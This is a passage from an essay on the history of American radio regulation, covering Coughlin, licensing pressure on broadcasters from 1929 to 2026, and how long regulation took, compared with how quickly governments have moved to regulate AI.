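Coughlin's contracts with stations ran out over the following months, and hardly any stations would renew them. He left the air in the spring of 1940, so accounts that say he was silenced in 1938 are off by about a year and a half. He kept publishing his newspaper, *Social Justice*, until 1942, when the federal government acted against him directly by barring it from the mail under the Espionage Act of 1917, a wartime law. That year, his church superiors also told him to give up either politics or the priesthood.

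### Did the stations act on their own?

When Coughlin could not find enough stations, the association called this "a real milestone in self regulation" and said its headquarters had not contacted any station about the matter, apart from one committee statement (Jewish Telegraphic Agency). There is a good case for believing the association. CBS dropped Coughlin eight years before the code existed. Flamm objected to a particular speech after reading it. In 1939 the FCC told angry members of Congress that the code was voluntary and that the commission had played no part in writing or enforcing it. Stations that wanted to keep Coughlin said so openly in the trade press, which they were unlikely to do if they expected the FCC to punish them for it.

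Broadcasters also had commercial reasons to refuse to sell time for controversy. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Broadcasting of Controversial Issues* notes that the policy kept stations from offending listeners and advertisers. An owner who was tired of pickets could now cite the code as the reason for refusing.

The best evidence for fear of the government comes from the committee's meeting. Shepard brought two lawyers, one of them a former commissioner. The other, Paul Spearman, warned that if the association publicly named a station for defying the code, rivals might apply for its frequency, according to Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939). Spearman had a reason to exaggerate, since he was arguing against enforcement for a client who wanted to keep Coughlin. But the danger was real. The Mayflower company tried to take the frequency of WAAB in Boston, which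 carried Coughlin, in the case that led the FCC to ban editorials in 1941.

A week before the ruling, the FCC's new chairman, James Lawrence Fly, had also stated the commission's position in reply to liquor dealers who complained that a Rochester station would not sell them time. He said that the FCC could not force a station to carry anyone except a candidate, but that stations which discussed controversial political issues had to give a "well-rounded" presentation rather than a one-sided one. A station that sold Coughlin an hour every Sunday and turned away people who wanted to answer him would have had trouble meeting that standard.

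Neither explanation is enough by itself. If fear of losing a licence had been decisive, stations should have dropped Coughlin in the winter of 1938, when the letters were pouring in, but more than forty still carried him the next autumn. Yet the association had little power to make them stop. The harshest penalty anyone discussed was expulsion, and Broadcasting doubted that it would be used. Spearman's warning suggests that the code worked partly because a station that ignored it could have to explain itself when its licence came up for renewal. Private owners made the decision to drop him, but the licence made keeping him riskier. AI companies also write rules for their own products, but they don't have to renew a licence to operate.

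### Who else could not buy time

On 10 October the committee refused paid broadcasts for the Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions. In California, where a pension scheme was on the ballot, both sides could still buy airtime. The rule also covered the ACLU itself, the Ford Motor Company and Joseph Rutherford, the leader of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Rutherford's sponsored talks could also violate the ban on religious attacks.

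Cole, one of the few people rebutting Coughlin's claims on the air, had been paying for time on other stations to do so. The ruling also took away his right to buy that time. He called it fair and said he would keep to uncontroversial subjects.

Enforcement was uneven. Elliott Roosevelt, the president's son, was giving his opinions on neutrality in his broadcasts, and Broadcasting ran a headline saying he was ignoring the code. Patt had asked whether the commentators he named could ever again give an opinion on a sponsored programme, but the association said none of them was breaking the rule.

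Stations chose the subjects, speakers and hour for the free time that was supposed to make up for this. A pension campaigner who could afford airtime but was not invited to speak was worse off than before. Broadcasters largely kept to the no-sale rule for decades after Coughlin left the air.

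## Licensing power used against dissent

Many letter-writers asked the FCC to ban Coughlin. Doing so would have required the kind of power that Samples and Matzko warn about, which officials can use to silence critics as well as liars. Shuler's removal partly supports their warning, but he was one minister with local enemies. Cases involving whole groups of stations, and broadcasters who annoyed a president, are a better test.

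### "Propaganda" stations

In 1929 the FRC had to choose among Chicago-area stations that wanted the same frequency. The commissioners reasoned that the band was too small for every religious, political and economic school of thought to have a station, and that licensing only some would give those groups an unfair advantage and leave fewer stations for the general public. They called stations run by such groups "propaganda stations" but said they did not mean the term as an insult. An appeals court reversed the decision on other grounds in *Great Lakes Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission* (1930). The Supreme Court still cited the FRC's decision in its *Red Lion* ruling as an early source of the fairness doctrine.

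The argument makes sense if frequencies are scarce, since nobody else nearby can use a frequency given to the Socialists. But it treated a station that carried advertisements and network comedy as neutral, and a trade union's station as partisan. The commissioners did not need to find that a propaganda station had broadcast anything false.

The commission applied the label to WCFL, which belonged to the Chicago Federation of Labor, and to WEVD in New York, which the Socialist Party had named after its late leader, Eugene V. Debs. Both stations survived because they could rally national support, including from the philosopher John Dewey, who spoke up for WEVD. Two Chicago stations without such support, WIBO and WPCC, lost their frequency in 1933 to a station in Gary, Indiana. According to Samples and Matzko, the commission wanted better geographical balance, but it also praised the Gary station's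 programmes for immigrants, which stressed loyalty and American ideals.

Far more non-profit stations disappeared without any ruling on their opinions. Non-profit bodies, mostly colleges and universities, owned well over 200 stations in 1925, about two-fifths of the total. By 1934 non-profit broadcasting made up only 2 per cent of air time, according to the Benton Institute's *From AM radio to satellite TV*, which summarises an essay by an FCC lawyer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a college station could survive with only a few hours a week. Education by Radio's *Radio Channels for College Stations* (1931) counts only stations run by schools and government agencies, which fell from 105 in 1926 to 58 in 1931. The country had about 600 stations both before and after this fall, so a general decline in station numbers does not explain it.

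The commission's choices caused some of the loss. It gave the best frequencies to stations that sought large audiences. The historian Allison Perlman told the Broadband Breakfast panel that the commission saw labour, educational and immigrant stations as serving narrow audiences. It also rejected educational applicants because their state or zone had used up its quota, although commercial stations had put one zone more than 100 per cent over its quota, as Education by Radio complained.

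Hearings hurt stations even when the commission had nothing against them. A commercial rival could apply repeatedly for a college's frequency, and the college had to pay to defend it each time. Nebraska Wesleyan University, which had been broadcasting since October 1920, closed its station, WCAJ, on 1 August 1933. Tyler (1933), in *Educational Broadcasting Station Succumbs to Commercial Attack*, blamed repeated commercial challenges that had used up its money. Tyler worked for a committee that campaigned for educational radio, so he had reason to blame the rivals. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3* blames commercial competition too, but also pressure from the FRC and the schools' own lack of "resources and resourcefulness". More than 20 educational stations went off the air in the first seven months of 1930, during the Depression.

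Few of these colleges were dissenters, and their closures should not be counted as censorship. The labour and socialist stations are better evidence for the objection, but both kept their licences. The system had a larger, indirect effect. It favoured big general audiences, which left fewer owners with unusual opinions. Frost's *Education's Own Stations* records that, during the debates on the 1934 Act, members of Congress proposed reserving a share of frequencies, but Congress reserved none.

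### Presidents and their critics

Franklin Roosevelt worried about newspapers, which owned a third of radio stations by 1939 and mostly opposed him. According to Samples and Matzko, his administration used back channels during the 1936 campaign to urge the FCC to deny or delay licences for hostile papers. In December 1940 he asked the FCC's chairman, James Lawrence Fly, when he would hold a hearing on newspaper ownership. Fly opened one in March 1941 and stopped it after 17 days without proposing a ban. But he had stopped giving newspapers the new FM licences, and the freeze lasted until his successor ended the inquiry, about two and a half years after the hearings.

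The Kennedy administration targeted about a dozen right-wing broadcasters, including McIntire and Hargis, who in 1963 were attacking the president's treaty to ban most nuclear tests. Kennedy told his new FCC chairman, E. William Henry, that it was "important that stations be kept fair", and two months later Henry announced that the FCC would consider listeners' fairness complaints when it renewed licences. The White House then secretly organised a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which demanded airtime to reply and threatened to complain if stations refused. When a small station in Cullman, Alabama, offered the committee airtime at its usual price, the FCC ruled that stations must give the time free to anyone who said they could not pay.

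Having to give opponents free reply time made paid political programmes a bad deal for small stations. The Democratic National Committee used complaints to obtain some 1,700 free broadcasts in the final weeks of the 1964 election. The administration also had the tax authorities audit conservative broadcasters. Hundreds of stations eventually dropped conservative programmes, and Samples and Matzko call this "the most successful episode of U.S. government censorship" in half a century.

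Nobody has established which stations dropped programmes because of pressure and which did so for ordinary business reasons. Still, the complaints were a deliberate campaign, and they succeeded without the FCC deciding whether anything on the programmes was false. Perlman defended the doctrine to Broadband Breakfast's panel because civil rights, feminist and environmental groups could use it too. These groups seldom came close to making a station lose its licence, but local managers started paying attention to people they had ignored. A White House can use the same complaint process while hiding its role behind a committee.

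One right-wing station, WXUR near Philadelphia, did lose its licence. It belonged to a seminary that McIntire controlled. In 1970, under a Republican president, the FCC refused to renew the licence because the station had broken the fairness doctrine and misled the commission about its programming plans. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 1972, but misleading the commission was the only ground that all the judges in the majority accepted.

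Richard Nixon's staff studied Kennedy's methods and used them against the television networks. After private meetings with network executives in 1970, Nixon's aide Charles Colson reported that they were "very much afraid of us". Late in 1972 the administration proposed holding local stations responsible at license renewal for bias in the network news they carried. Newspapers and broadcasters attacked the plan, and the Watergate scandal soon left Nixon's staff little time for it.

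### German radio before and after January 1933

German governments went further than licensing by controlling the broadcasting companies and deciding which parties could speak on air. A 1926 regulation banned political content, but in 1929 the government started using radio to campaign against a referendum on rejecting war reparations, which the Nazis and other right-wing parties backed. From then on, listeners heard ministers and pro-government news. The Nazis were almost completely shut out, and their politicians appeared on air only four times between 1923 and 29 January 1933.

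Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, measured how this affected the Nazi vote. Much as Wang did for Coughlin, they used transmitter data to predict signal strength in 958 districts at each of the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to March 1933. Engineers kept adding and upgrading transmitters, which changed districts' reception between elections. The researchers could therefore compare each district with itself over time as well as with other districts.

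While the broadcasts favoured the government, the Nazis gained less in areas with better radio reception. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930, instead of 18.2. That would have put them close to the largest party, the Social Democrats, who won 24.5 per cent.

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and over the next five weeks Nazi officials spoke on the radio 28 times. Hitler, who had never been allowed on the air before, gave 16 of those speeches. Every party except the Nazis and their coalition partner lost access. In the election of 5 March, Nazi gains were larger where radio reception was better. The party won 43.9 per cent of the vote, and researchers estimate that it would have won 41.0 per cent if the radio had been switched off in January. The difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the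 November election.

Signal strength did not predict outcomes from before radio became political, which supports the method. The counterfactual totals are less certain than the direction of the effect because they describe a Germany with no radio, a situation no district experienced. Radio was only one cause of the March result. The Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings, and they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

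The 1930 result is encouraging, perhaps the best available, for anyone who wants the state to keep dangerous speakers off the air, but the next government could use the same controls. In the second half of 1932, Franz von Papen's government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry and ordered them to carry a daily "Government Hour". Hitler's ministers would probably have seized private stations too, since they had closed all the independent newspapers by the summer of 1933. But taking over stations from many separate owners would have taken time, and the election was five weeks away when Hitler took office.

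### The FCC and the networks, 2025 and 2026

Brendan Carr became chairman of the FCC in January 2025, at the start of Donald Trump's second term. Within days he reopened a news distortion complaint that his predecessor had dismissed. It accused CBS of misleadingly editing an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. The FCC's news distortion policy sets a high standard of proof, which gave CBS a good defence, but its parent company, Paramount, also needed the FCC's approval for a merger. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over the same interview, and the FCC approved the merger later that month. Paramount said the settlement and the merger approval were unrelated.

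Carr's predecessor had also dismissed a petition against the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station. The petition relied on false claims about the 2020 election that Fox had aired on its cable news channel. Carr did not reopen that case, though it is the one most clearly about falsehood among these disputes. The group behind the petition has asked an appeals court to make the FCC review its case, and accuses the agency of evading the courts, according to Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*. The FCC denies that it is stalling.

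The longest fight has been with ABC, which Disney owns. In September 2025, after the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk, Carr warned that the FCC could deal with them "the easy way or the hard way". ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. On 28 April 2026, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply early to renew their licenses. The reviews were not due until October 2028, according to *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026). Trump had called for Kimmel's dismissal the day before the order, after another joke.

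The FCC says that the order had nothing to do with Kimmel. Its lawyers say in *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) that the agency had been investigating since early 2025 whether Disney's diversity policies discriminated by race or sex. They argue that the answer Disney sent on 21 April was inadequate, and that a long-standing rule allows early renewal when an investigation needs it. They also argue that frequencies are scarce, so broadcasters who get them for free owe the public something in return. Carr made the same argument on television, describing the licence as a deal with the American people (Noveck, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, 2026).

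Critics think the investigation was a pretext. The American Civil Liberties Union and three other groups told the FCC that protected speech had motivated the review, in the *Comments of American Civil Liberties Union, Future of Free Speech* (2026). Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, called it a use of the agency as "a partisan political weapon" in the *Comment of Representative Jamie Raskin* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show whether they are right, because Disney's answer and Trump's demand both came in the week before the order. In July, Carr linked license renewal to ABC's refusal to carry a speech by Trump, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026). This made the FCC's case harder to defend, because the refusal had no bearing on how the network hires.

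ABC sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences while the case continues, writing that it was "not a close case" and that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She reasoned that the threat of losing a licence was so serious that the proceeding alone would scare an ordinary broadcaster out of speaking, according to Inquisitr's *Judge Loren AliKhan bars FCC from early review of ABC licenses* (2026). Carr says the FCC will appeal.

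### Do courts, hearings and commissioners prevent abuse?

Defenders of licensing can point to that ruling and to the stronger protections Congress has enacted since Shuler's day. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest and has no serious violations or pattern of abuse. The licence also stays in force until the last appeal is over, whereas Shuler was off the air throughout his appeal.

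In the earlier cases, however, the courts gave little protection. They upheld Shuler's removal, and in *Red Lion* they upheld the reply rules that the Democrats had used against conservative programmes. Even ABC, whose owner Disney can afford a long lawsuit, waited almost seven months after the FCC's order for an injunction. According to AP's *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses for now* (2026), AliKhan also refused to bar informal threats because the network had not specified what they might be. The pressure on Paramount in 2025 and on the networks under Nixon was largely informal, with no FCC order for a judge to strike down.

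Hearings gave stations a chance to answer, but the commissioners could overrule the examiner, as they did in Shuler's case. WCAJ's problem was having to attend hearings at all.

An independent commission works as a check only if its members are willing to disappoint the president who appointed them. Fly partly did this when he let Roosevelt's newspaper inquiry lapse. According to Masnick and Bode, fierce critics of Carr, Trump withdrew the renomination of the Republican commissioner Mike O'Rielly after O'Rielly expressed doubts in 2020 about Trump's plans for regulating online speech. In November 2026 the FCC had only three members. Its one Democrat, Anna Gomez, called the commission "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

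Gomez is right about ABC so far, but broadcasters often don't challenge the threats. The safeguards have protected licences much better than they have protected stations from pressure. Pressure takes officials little effort and leaves courts nothing to review. The safeguards also protect frauds. Under present law, a broadcaster like Brinkley who lost his licence could keep prescribing on the air until his last appeal failed.

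## How long radio regulation took

Radio regulation in the United States took four months, six years or almost twenty-nine years, depending on which event is counted as the start and which rule as the end. The comparison with AI is hopeful only if regulators acted soon enough to matter, so it depends heavily on the choice of dates.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Officials draft a radio bill, January 1905 | Radio Act of 1912, 13 August 1912 | 7 years 7 months |
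| Titanic sinks, 15 April 1912 | Radio Act of 1912 | 4 months |
| KDKA's election broadcast, 2 November 1920 | First frequencies for broadcasting, 1 December 1921 | 13 months |
| KDKA | Radio Act of 1927, 23 February 1927 | 6 years 4 months |
| *Intercity* ruling, 5 February 1923 | Radio Act of 1927 | 4 years |
| *Zenith* ruling, 16 April 1926 | Radio Act of 1927 | 10 months |
| KDKA | Commission refuses Brinkley's licence, 13 June 1930 | 9 years 7 months |
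| KDKA | Broadcasters' code against selling time for controversy, 11 July 1939 | 18 years 8 months |
| KDKA | Fairness doctrine, June 1949 | 28 years 7 months |
| *The War of the Worlds*, 30 October 1938 | FCC rule against hoaxes, 1992 | Over 53 years |

Brinkley's is the earliest well-known case of the commission refusing a station a licence over what it broadcast, though the commission may have refused an obscure station earlier, partly because of its programmes.

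The New York Times published a comparison of this kind in 2023, *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?* Such an article could easily put the delay for radio at about twenty years. The Federal Judicial Center notes that broadcasting a human voice had been possible since 1906. Congress passed its first law designed for broadcasting 21 years later, in 1927. Counting from Marconi's transatlantic signal of 1901 gives 26 years to the same law, or 11 to the Radio Act of 1912.

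The twenty-year figure measures the time from an invention to a law, and for about fourteen of those years there was almost nothing on the air for the public to hear. November 1920 is a better starting point for measuring how quickly officials respond to a medium that people use. A fair comparison would then measure the response to AI from when the public gained access to it, not from when researchers first built it.

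### The Titanic and the Act of 1912

The four-month response is the fastest to any disaster in the table, but most of the work came before the disaster. In January 1905 three government departments considered a draft law requiring a licence for any transmitter likely to cause interference. In September 1906 amateur and commercial stations around Boston blocked messages to President Theodore Roosevelt, who was on a ship off Cape Cod. Roosevelt was furious and ordered the Navy to write a memorandum on controlling radio. Members of Congress introduced three bills in 1908, one of them nearly identical to the 1905 draft. The young radio industry opposed them, and Congress adjourned without a vote, as Tenhula and Frank recount.

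Congress passed a modest law in 1910 that required steamers carrying fifty or more people to have a radio and a skilled operator. The law didn't mention interference.

Meanwhile the Senate had declined to approve an international radio treaty signed in Berlin in 1906. It approved the treaty on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the Titanic sank, because otherwise the United States would not have been invited to the next conference, in London. The treaty required the country to organise its stations so that they did not interfere with one another, and the U.S. Supreme Court later cited this obligation as the reason for the 1912 Act. Congress would probably have passed some radio law that year even if the Titanic had not sunk. The sinking added urgency, partly because a ship less than ten miles away could have helped if its radio operator had been listening.

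### Hoover's rules and the courts

The 1912 Act worked well enough while there were more frequencies than stations. The Commerce Department made its first rules for broadcasting in December 1921, only thirteen months after KDKA went on the air. They put entertainment on 833 kilohertz and market and weather reports on 619. The department soon crowded several hundred stations onto two frequencies, 833 and 750.

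Herbert Hoover became Secretary of Commerce in 1921 and held four national radio conferences, one a year from 1922. The Navy and the Post Office had each tried to take sole control of radio after the First World War, and Hoover worked with the industry to prevent that. On the advice of the 1923 and 1924 conferences, he stopped putting all stations on the same two frequencies and assigned specific frequencies to individual stations. When the band filled up, he limited stations' power and hours so that they could share it.

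Hoover did all this without a new law. He relied on the 1912 Act, which said that a licence should state the station's wavelength and hours. He was already asking Congress for new legislation in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, an early article for the magazine Radio Broadcast. He called the situation "simply intolerable" and said that his department had no adequate solution until Congress acted.

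The courts took away Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover's authority over radio licensing in two stages. In 1921 his department refused to renew the licence of the Intercity Radio Company, which sent telegraph messages between New York and other cities, because it could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with others. The company sued, and in February 1923 the federal appeals court in Washington ordered Hoover to issue the licence. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc*, quoted the House committee that had recommended the 1912 Act. The committee had described licensing as "an enumeration of the wireless stations", much like the government's register of some 25,000 merchant ships. Hoover could still choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference, but he could not refuse anyone a licence.

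The Zenith Radio Corporation then challenged Hoover's power to choose. Its licence for a station near Chicago allowed it two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's station in Denver did not want them. In December 1925 Zenith deliberately broadcast at other times and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted it. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Wilkerson (1926) found for the company, holding that Congress had written its own list of regulations into the 1912 Act and had not authorised the Secretary to add to it. He also found that Congress had given Hoover no standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric that was clear enough to support a criminal conviction.

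On 8 July 1926 the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, advised Hoover that he could not control stations' frequencies, power or hours. According to the decision in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, Donovan also told him that he could not limit how long a licence lasted. The next day Hoover gave up trying to control stations, urged them to regulate themselves, and warned anyone building a new one that they "must proceed entirely at their own risk".

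Almost 200 new stations opened before Congress acted. They used whatever frequencies they liked, and existing stations changed frequency and raised their power. The Supreme Court later wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard".

Hoover's system had lasted more than four years with little legal force behind it. Most stations complied because they were better off with an assigned frequency than without one. One company, which had only two hours of airtime a week and so little to lose, brought it down.

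### Towns and cities

Some local governments acted before Congress did. By 1923, residents of Atchison, Kansas, had climbed electric poles carrying up to 2,300 volts and attached about 300 aerials to improve their reception. The town responded with a rule against interference, which made it unlawful for anyone "unnecessarily and electrically to disturb the atmosphere" within the city limits. *Regulation Before Regulation* (Kirkpatrick, 2011) collects many similar rules. Most targeted badly insulated electrical equipment rather than broadcasters, so in some places a resident could break the law by using a faulty toaster.

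Chicago's mayor appointed a radio commission in 1924. In early 1927 Milwaukee's council tried to make local stations go silent one night a week so that residents could hear distant ones. Many stations elsewhere had already been going silent voluntarily.

Minneapolis went furthest, just before the federal Act passed. It ordered stations to move their towers outside the city, with more powerful stations having to move further out, and banned local stations from broadcasting at the same time. If a station refused, the city could cut off its electricity, a sanction that did not depend on any federal licence.

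Local rules could not last, because radio signals crossed state lines. In *Whitehurst v. Grimes* (1927), a federal court struck down a local tax on broadcasters, ruling that all radio communication was interstate. The new federal commission ordered a study of local regulations and began a legal campaign against them.

Kirkpatrick argues that Congress passed the 1927 Act partly to contain these local rules. The rules may have made federal officials more anxious for a law, but the Minneapolis ordinance came too late to help cause the Act, because both houses of Congress had already passed a radio bill. The ordinances are better evidence of how quickly local governments could act. A town council could pass a rule within a few years of radio's arrival, but the rule only covered sources of interference inside the town.

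### Why Congress acted

The House passed its bill on 15 March 1926, a month before the *Zenith* ruling, so the ruling can't have prompted the legislation. The ten months in the table are the time Congress took to finish it. The Senate passed a different version on 2 July, a week before Hoover gave up trying to regulate radio. In December President Coolidge told Congress that the confusion threatened to destroy radio's value, and the next day Congress passed a stopgap resolution that limited the length of licences. The two houses agreed on a final text early in 1927, and Coolidge signed it on 23 February.

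As part of the compromise, the Act created the Federal Radio Commission as a temporary body that would hand most of its powers to the Secretary of Commerce after one year. The commission had not finished its work when the year ended, so Congress extended its powers for another year in March 1928 and indefinitely in December 1929.

Interference was the problem both in 1908, when an attempt to regulate radio failed, and in 1927, when one succeeded. In 1908 it mostly affected naval officers, other wireless operators and, once, the president, and the industry opposed regulation. By 1926 millions of people had receivers and could hear the interference. Time described "a storm of pained and angry protest from listeners", and broadcasters were losing their audiences to the noise. The industry had asked Congress for a law at the conference of November 1925, and Congress passed one fifteen months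 later.

The facts were also easy to establish, since a listener, a station owner and a senator could all hear two programmes coming through at once, whatever they thought of either one.

The industry did not get everything it wanted. At the 1925 conference Hoover suggested that regional boards choose who got licences in their areas, and broadcasters protested that this would bring local politics into licensing. Owen Young, the chairman of General Electric, wrote to Hoover that he had his "heart set" on national broadcasting. Hoover replied that the country would not be content without some regional representation. Congress divided the country into five zones, each with a commissioner, but had a single body in Washington choose the licensees.

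Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934 for a more bureaucratic reason, to put radio, telephone and telegraph regulation under one agency, the new FCC. Until then, radio had its own commission, while the Interstate Commerce Commission, best known for regulating railways, was responsible for telephone and telegraph companies. The Supreme Court observed in 1940 that the aims of radio law had stayed "substantially unaltered since 1927". The 1934 Act is therefore weak evidence of how fast governments respond to a new medium, although comparisons sometimes date the start of radio regulation from it.

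### Why falsehood took longer

Listeners could tell that something was wrong when they heard the whistle of interference, but not when they believed a quack's advice. Brinkley was popular with his listeners, other stations lost little when he prescribed for them, and no conference of broadcasters asked Congress for a law against him.

Lawmakers acted sooner against falsehoods that interfered with someone powerful. The first general radio law, in 1912, banned the fake signals that had troubled the Navy.

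The commission refused Brinkley's licence three years and four months after the 1927 Act, which was fairly quick given that the Act was not written with him in mind. Congress wrote the Act's vague public interest test mainly for choosing among too many applicants, but the commission could also use it against a broadcaster who was dangerous for another reason. If the commission had needed a new law on medical claims, it might have waited until the Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938. A vague law written for one problem can shorten the response to the next one, but it leaves officials to decide what it covers, as Shuler found.

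Later responses were slower, and most did not address whether broadcasts were true. The broadcasters' code appeared less than eight months after Coughlin's speech blaming Jews for communism, but thirteen years after his first broadcast. The code banned selling airtime for controversial subjects, and the fairness doctrine followed ten years later. Neither rule depended on whether a speaker was honest, so neither date is evidence of how quickly regulators stopped lies.

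Officials could also respond quickly without making a rule. The FCC's chairman settled the controversy over Orson Welles's 1938 "War of the Worlds" broadcast with the networks in eight days, but the FCC didn't adopt a rule against hoaxes until 1992.

All these periods end with a decision, but the harm may continue after it. Measured from KDKA's first broadcast to the closing of Brinkley's last Mexican station in about 1941, the response took more than twenty years.

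### Licences that expired every ninety days

Once it existed, the Federal Radio Commission could work fast because licences were short-term. It first met on 15 March 1927 (Federal Radio Commission, 1928). According to its first report, it reassigned all the broadcasting stations, and new licences took effect on 15 June (Federal Radio Commission, 1927).

That first attempt left far too many stations on the air. But broadcast licences ran for only 90 days, and they all expired on the same day. The commission could change a station's frequency or power by letting the old licence run out and writing different terms into the next one, without revoking anything or proving that the station had done wrong. This allowed it to move most American stations to new frequencies in November 1928, seventeen months after its first plan. If it had issued licences for the three years that the Act allowed, they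 would have lasted until June 1930.

The same deadlines helped with individual broadcasters. The commission took 39 days from notifying Brinkley's station of its charges to voting against renewal.

Short license terms also created a lot of work. In the year to June 1931, the commission received more than 550 applications of all kinds a week, according to the Federal Radio Commission's *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1931* (1931). It granted 27,747 and denied 584, or about one in fifty. Its small staff had been receiving renewals for every broadcasting station at once, four times a year, so the commission began to stagger the expiry dates. This eased the load, but the commission no longer had a shared expiry date on which it could rearrange the whole band.

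Licence terms lengthened as the band settled down:

| Period | Usual or maximum term for a radio station | Renewals in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 to about 1931 | 90 days | About 40 |
| By 1933 | 6 months | 20 |
| From about 1939 | 1 year | 10 |
| Early 1940s | 2 years | 5 |
| By 1946 | 3 years | 3 |
| From 1981 | Up to 7 years | 1 or 2 |
| Now | Up to 8 years | 1 or 2 |

The dates around 1940 are approximate. The FCC proposed the one-year license term in April 1939, according to NAB (1939), and an FCC annual report from about 1941 lists a further extension, probably to two years. The commission could make these changes itself because they stayed within the Act's three-year limit. Only Congress could raise that limit, and in 1981 it set the limit for radio at seven years (U.S. Code, notes). The limit is now eight years (U.S. Code).

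The commission had many chances to refuse a station but rarely did. The American Historical Association called periodic licensing the basis of the FCC's power, but reported in the same pamphlet that stations were "almost without exception relicensed". Frequent renewal probably mattered most in the first few years, when the commission was still learning how many stations a channel could hold and needed to correct its mistakes.

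Short license terms also gave officials frequent chances to pressure a station they disliked, and longer terms reduced those chances. In 2026, ABC's renewals were more than two years away, so the FCC had to order early ones, which gave ABC a specific action to challenge in court.

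## How fast governments have acted on AI

KDKA began broadcasting to the American public in November 1920. The comparable event for general-purpose AI was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four years after KDKA's first broadcasts, Hoover was still assigning frequencies with little legal authority, and the Radio Act was more than two years away. Four years after ChatGPT's release, China, the European Union and three American states have rules written for general-purpose AI. By this measure, governments have acted faster on AI than the United States did on radio.

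The date a law passes can make a government look faster than it was, because companies may not have to obey the law until years later, and officials may not be able to check compliance until later still. For radio, these three dates were close together. The commission first met three weeks after Coolidge signed the Act, and its new licences took effect within four months. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024 but could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026.

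| Measure | Passed or issued | In force | From ChatGPT to force | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 8½ months | Enforced |
| Biden's executive order on AI safety | 30 October 2023 | Same day | 11 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| FCC ruling on AI voices in phone calls | 8 February 2024 | Same day | 1 year 2 months | In force |
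| EU AI Act, banned uses | July 2024 | 2 February 2025 | 2 years 2 months | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| China's labelling rules | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | 2 years 9 months | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | In force |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | 11 December 2025 | Same day | 3 years | In force, but the state laws stand |
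| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 4 years 1 month | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | July 2024 | 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) | 5 years | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI inside regulated products | July 2024 | 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) | 5 years 8 months | Postponed |

China moved first. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules in April 2023 and final rules, written with six other agencies, in July. Two weeks after the rules took effect, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public with official approval. The regulator could act quickly because it already supervised online services, needed no vote in a legislature, and had issued rules on synthetic text, voices and images five days before ChatGPT came out. China, the fastest government in the table, also used the new rules to control political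 speech by requiring AI output to uphold "core socialist values".

### Europe passes a law and postpones it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The EU published the Act three years and three months after the Commission proposed it.

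The strictest duties fall on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and a second one that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in preparation. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their enforcement contact point was, seven months after the deadline.

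In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the high-risk duties. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legislators wrote in the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that they postponed the duties because late standards and late national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The amendment also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, as the European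 Commission's *AI Act* explains. That ban took effect in December 2026.

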